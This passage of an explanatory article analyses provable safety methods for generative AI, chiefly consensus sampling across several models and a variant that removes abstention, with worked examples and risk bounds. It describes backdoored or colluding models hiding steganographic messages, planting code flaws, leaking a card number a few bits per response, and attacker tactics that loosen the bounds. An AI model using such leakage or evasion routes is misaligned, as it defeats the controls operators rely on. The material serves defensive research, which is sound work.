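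The guide also measures whether an output is on topic, not whether it is safe. Dangerous medical advice uses much the same words as good medical advice, and the researchers doubt that VALID can distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. The guide isn't given the prompt, so a tax chatbot could answer "How often should I shower?" with "Once a year", an ordinary sentence about tax returns. An attacker might also get L to repeat a string that raises the probability of the output under G. The bound would still hold, but it would be looser for outputs containing that string. VALID therefore suits a service with a narrow subject, where almost everything harmful is also off topic. A general-purpose assistant has no narrow subject to train a guide on.

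### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, bound the total instead, by comparing several general models with each other. They address harm that inspection cannot find. A model could hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture (steganography) or plant a security flaw in a long program. Earlier proofs show that some hidden messages cannot be detected from the output alone by any classifier.

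The operator has M models and assumes that at least m of them are safe, without knowing which. (The paper calls these numbers k and s.) Each round works as follows:

1. Pick one of the M models at random and draw a completion y from it.
2. Compute the probability of y under all M models and sort the results from smallest to largest.
3. Deliver y with probability equal to the average of the m smallest values divided by the average of all M.
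4. Otherwise discard y and start another round. After R rounds, abstain.

In the example below, M = 3 and m = 2. Models 1 and 2 are safe, and model 3 has been tampered with so that it usually writes a program with a hidden flaw. The models can write only three programs, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
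|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound program A | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.05 | 0.2250 | 0.3500 | 64% |
| Sound program B | 0.399 | 0.599 | 0.05 | 0.2245 | 0.3493 | 64% |
| Flawed program | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0010 | 0.3007 | 0.33% |

Without the acceptance step, picking a model at random would deliver the flawed program 30% of the time. With the step, one round delivers it with a probability of 0.1%, the same as for either safe model. The rule rejects the program because only one model was likely to write it, so nobody has to recognise the flaw.

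### Why the risk is at most R times that of the safest models

The chance of drawing y in a given round is the average of all M probabilities. Multiplying by the chance of acceptance cancels that average, so a round delivers y with probability

average of the m smallest probabilities of y

Let Z be the sum of this quantity over all y. Each round returns an output with probability Z, so the chance of abstaining after R rounds is (1 − Z)^R.

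Now take any set of unsafe outputs, and let a model's risk be its total probability of writing one of them. For each output, the average of the m smallest probabilities is no greater than the average over any fixed group of m models, including the m with the lowest risk. Adding this up over the unsafe set, one round delivers an unsafe output with a probability no greater than the average risk of the m safest models. There are at most R rounds, so

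P(unsafe output) ≤ R × average risk of the m safest models

The proof works for any prompt and any definition of "unsafe", no matter how badly the other M − m models behave. In the example, Z is 0.4505 and the average risk of the two safest models is 0.1%.

| Rounds, R | Chance of abstaining | Chance of delivering the flawed program | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 0.21% | 0.5% |
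| 10 | 0.25% | 0.22% | 1.0% |

Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule using the same probabilities can lower the abstention rate without raising the worst-case ratio of its risk to that of a group of m models. They also limit how much information a hostile model can leak. It can only choose which of R completions, all drawn from the safe models, the system delivers, or make the system abstain. These R + 1 options can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits per response. With R = 15, the model can leak up to four bits per response, so it could leak a 67-bit credit card number in 17 responses.

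In a small test, the researchers generated pictures for 30 prompts with Janus-Pro-7B, an open image model. Two of the three sources were the ordinary model, and the third hid a made-up 67-bit card number in every picture. Consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%. The set-up was also favourable, because the two safe sources were the same model and agreed perfectly, and the third gave its own picture a probability of one. The researchers present the test as a check that the mechanism works rather than a test against a capable attacker.

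### Safe models that rarely agree

The risk bound holds even if the safe models disagree, but the system is useful only if they agree to some extent. Kalai and colleagues measure agreement by overlap, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives to that output. Overlap ranges from 0 for models with no outputs in common to 1 for identical models. If the safe models are in the majority, Z is at least their overlap divided by m. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R, which falls below 1% after 44 rounds.

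Real language models may overlap far less. In experiments by Vyas and colleagues, models had little overlap on long texts even when they were trained with the same method. Small differences in style, such as how often they use certain punctuation, can add up over a long answer. Running more rounds is a poor remedy because, if Z were one in a million, the system would need about 693,000 rounds to answer half of all requests, and the bound would then allow 693,000 times the risk of the safest models.

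Kalai and colleagues suggest several ways to increase the overlap. Short, tightly specified outputs, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula, leave less room for models to differ. For longer answers, a small trusted model could write the text using brief hints from larger ones. An operator could also multiply every acceptance probability by 2^L, capped at 1, which makes abstention rarer but raises the bound by the same factor.

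### An attack that works on every model

Consensus sampling's bound holds for every prompt, but unlike VALID's, its value depends on the prompt. On the attacked prompt from the running examples, the base model writes something unsafe 99% of the time. If the attack is equally effective on all three models, the average risk of the two safest is also 99%, and the bound rules out almost nothing. If the three models had identical distributions, consensus sampling would accept the first draw, and 99% of these requests would end with an unsafe completion. The ordinary classifier loop with ten draws returns an unsafe completion for 9.1% of them.

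Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model during training, and with M = 3 and m = 2 the attacker would have to plant the same one in two separately built models. A jailbreak is a prompt that defeats a model's safety training, and researchers have found some that work on many models.

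The rule also does little about harm that safe models produce fairly often. Its bound multiplies their risk by R, so the result is tolerable only if that risk is very low. In a synthetic test with strings of bits, one source hid a message of 1 to 16 bits. Consensus sampling hardly suppressed a one-bit message, which appears by chance in half of the safe sources' outputs, but it made longer messages much rarer.

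### Removing abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often to be practical. Its alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, runs the same R rounds but saves every rejected completion with its acceptance probability. If no round succeeds, it still returns an answer. It takes up to m of the saved completions with the highest acceptance probabilities and returns the one whose M − m highest model probabilities have the largest sum.

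The risk bound gains a second term:

P(unsafe output) ≤ R × average risk of the m safest models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the chance that this last step returns something unsafe. The paper's safety claim depends on (1 − Z)^R being negligible. But (1 − Z)^R is exactly how often consensus sampling abstains. If it is negligible, there was hardly any abstention to remove, and if it is large, so is the extra risk that the bound allows.

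In the three-model example with R = 5, consensus sampling abstains on 5% of requests. Reliable Consensus Sampling would answer each of these with one of five rejected programs, more than half of which are flawed on average. If it counts repeated programs separately, it would choose a flawed one about a quarter of the time. This would raise the overall chance of delivering the flawed program from 0.21% to about 1.5%, which is three times what the original bound allows. With R = 10, both the abstention rate and the increase in risk would be negligible.

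The final choice adds to the problem because it favours the completion with the highest model probabilities, and a hostile model can assign any probability to its own outputs. This step is meant to counter a different tactic, in which hostile models give safe answers very low probabilities so that the loop rejects them.

The experiments simulated hostile models by altering the output probabilities of safe ones. The paper's "safe rate" is the share of requests answered by a safe model, whatever the answer contained, and abstentions appear to lower it. Subtracting the safe rate and the abstention rate from 100% gives the share answered by a hostile model.

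| | Safe rate | Abstained | Answered by a hostile model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling, hostile minority | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling, hostile minority | 82.9% | 0 | 17.1% |
| Consensus sampling, colluding hostile models | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling, colluding hostile models | 67.9% | 0 | 32.1% |

The new method answers far more requests from safe models, and a smaller proportion of its answers come from hostile ones. But it delivers about twice as many hostile answers in total. If every hostile answer were harmful, an operator who would give up 100 safe answers to prevent one leak would prefer to abstain.

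The paper also proposes a feedback step. When someone later finds that a delivered answer was unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave that answer the highest probability and stops using it for similar tasks. In simulations, about 90% of the models identified this way were hostile. However, the step needs a judgement about which answers are unsafe, and consensus sampling was meant to work without one.

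### Each permitted draw adds to the risk

VALID's bound is proportional to T, consensus sampling's to R, and a classifier loop's to K, because in each case the chances of a forbidden output add up over the draws.

The two examples differ in the size of the chance for each draw. Raising T from 1 to 10 in the VALID example moves the bound on one forbidden text from about 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁹, which is still negligible. In the three-model example, raising R from 1 to 10 moves the bound from 0.1% to 1%. The actual risk levels off at 0.22%, but an operator can't calculate that figure without knowing which outputs are unsafe.

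Repeated requests add to the risk here too, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. If the safest models have an average risk of one in a million on some prompt, sending it 1,000 times with R = 10 raises the bound to 1%.

An operator can combine consensus sampling with a classifier by delivering a completion only if both accept it. The consensus bound still holds because an extra reason to reject can't make any output more likely in a given round. The classifier bound also holds, with s and b measured on draws from the mixture of models. Only the classifier gives any protection against a jailbreak that works on every model, while protection against a planted flaw that no classifier can detect comes from the models' disagreement. Each draw needs one generation, one classifier check and a probability from each of the M models, and the system will refuse more often than with either rule alone.
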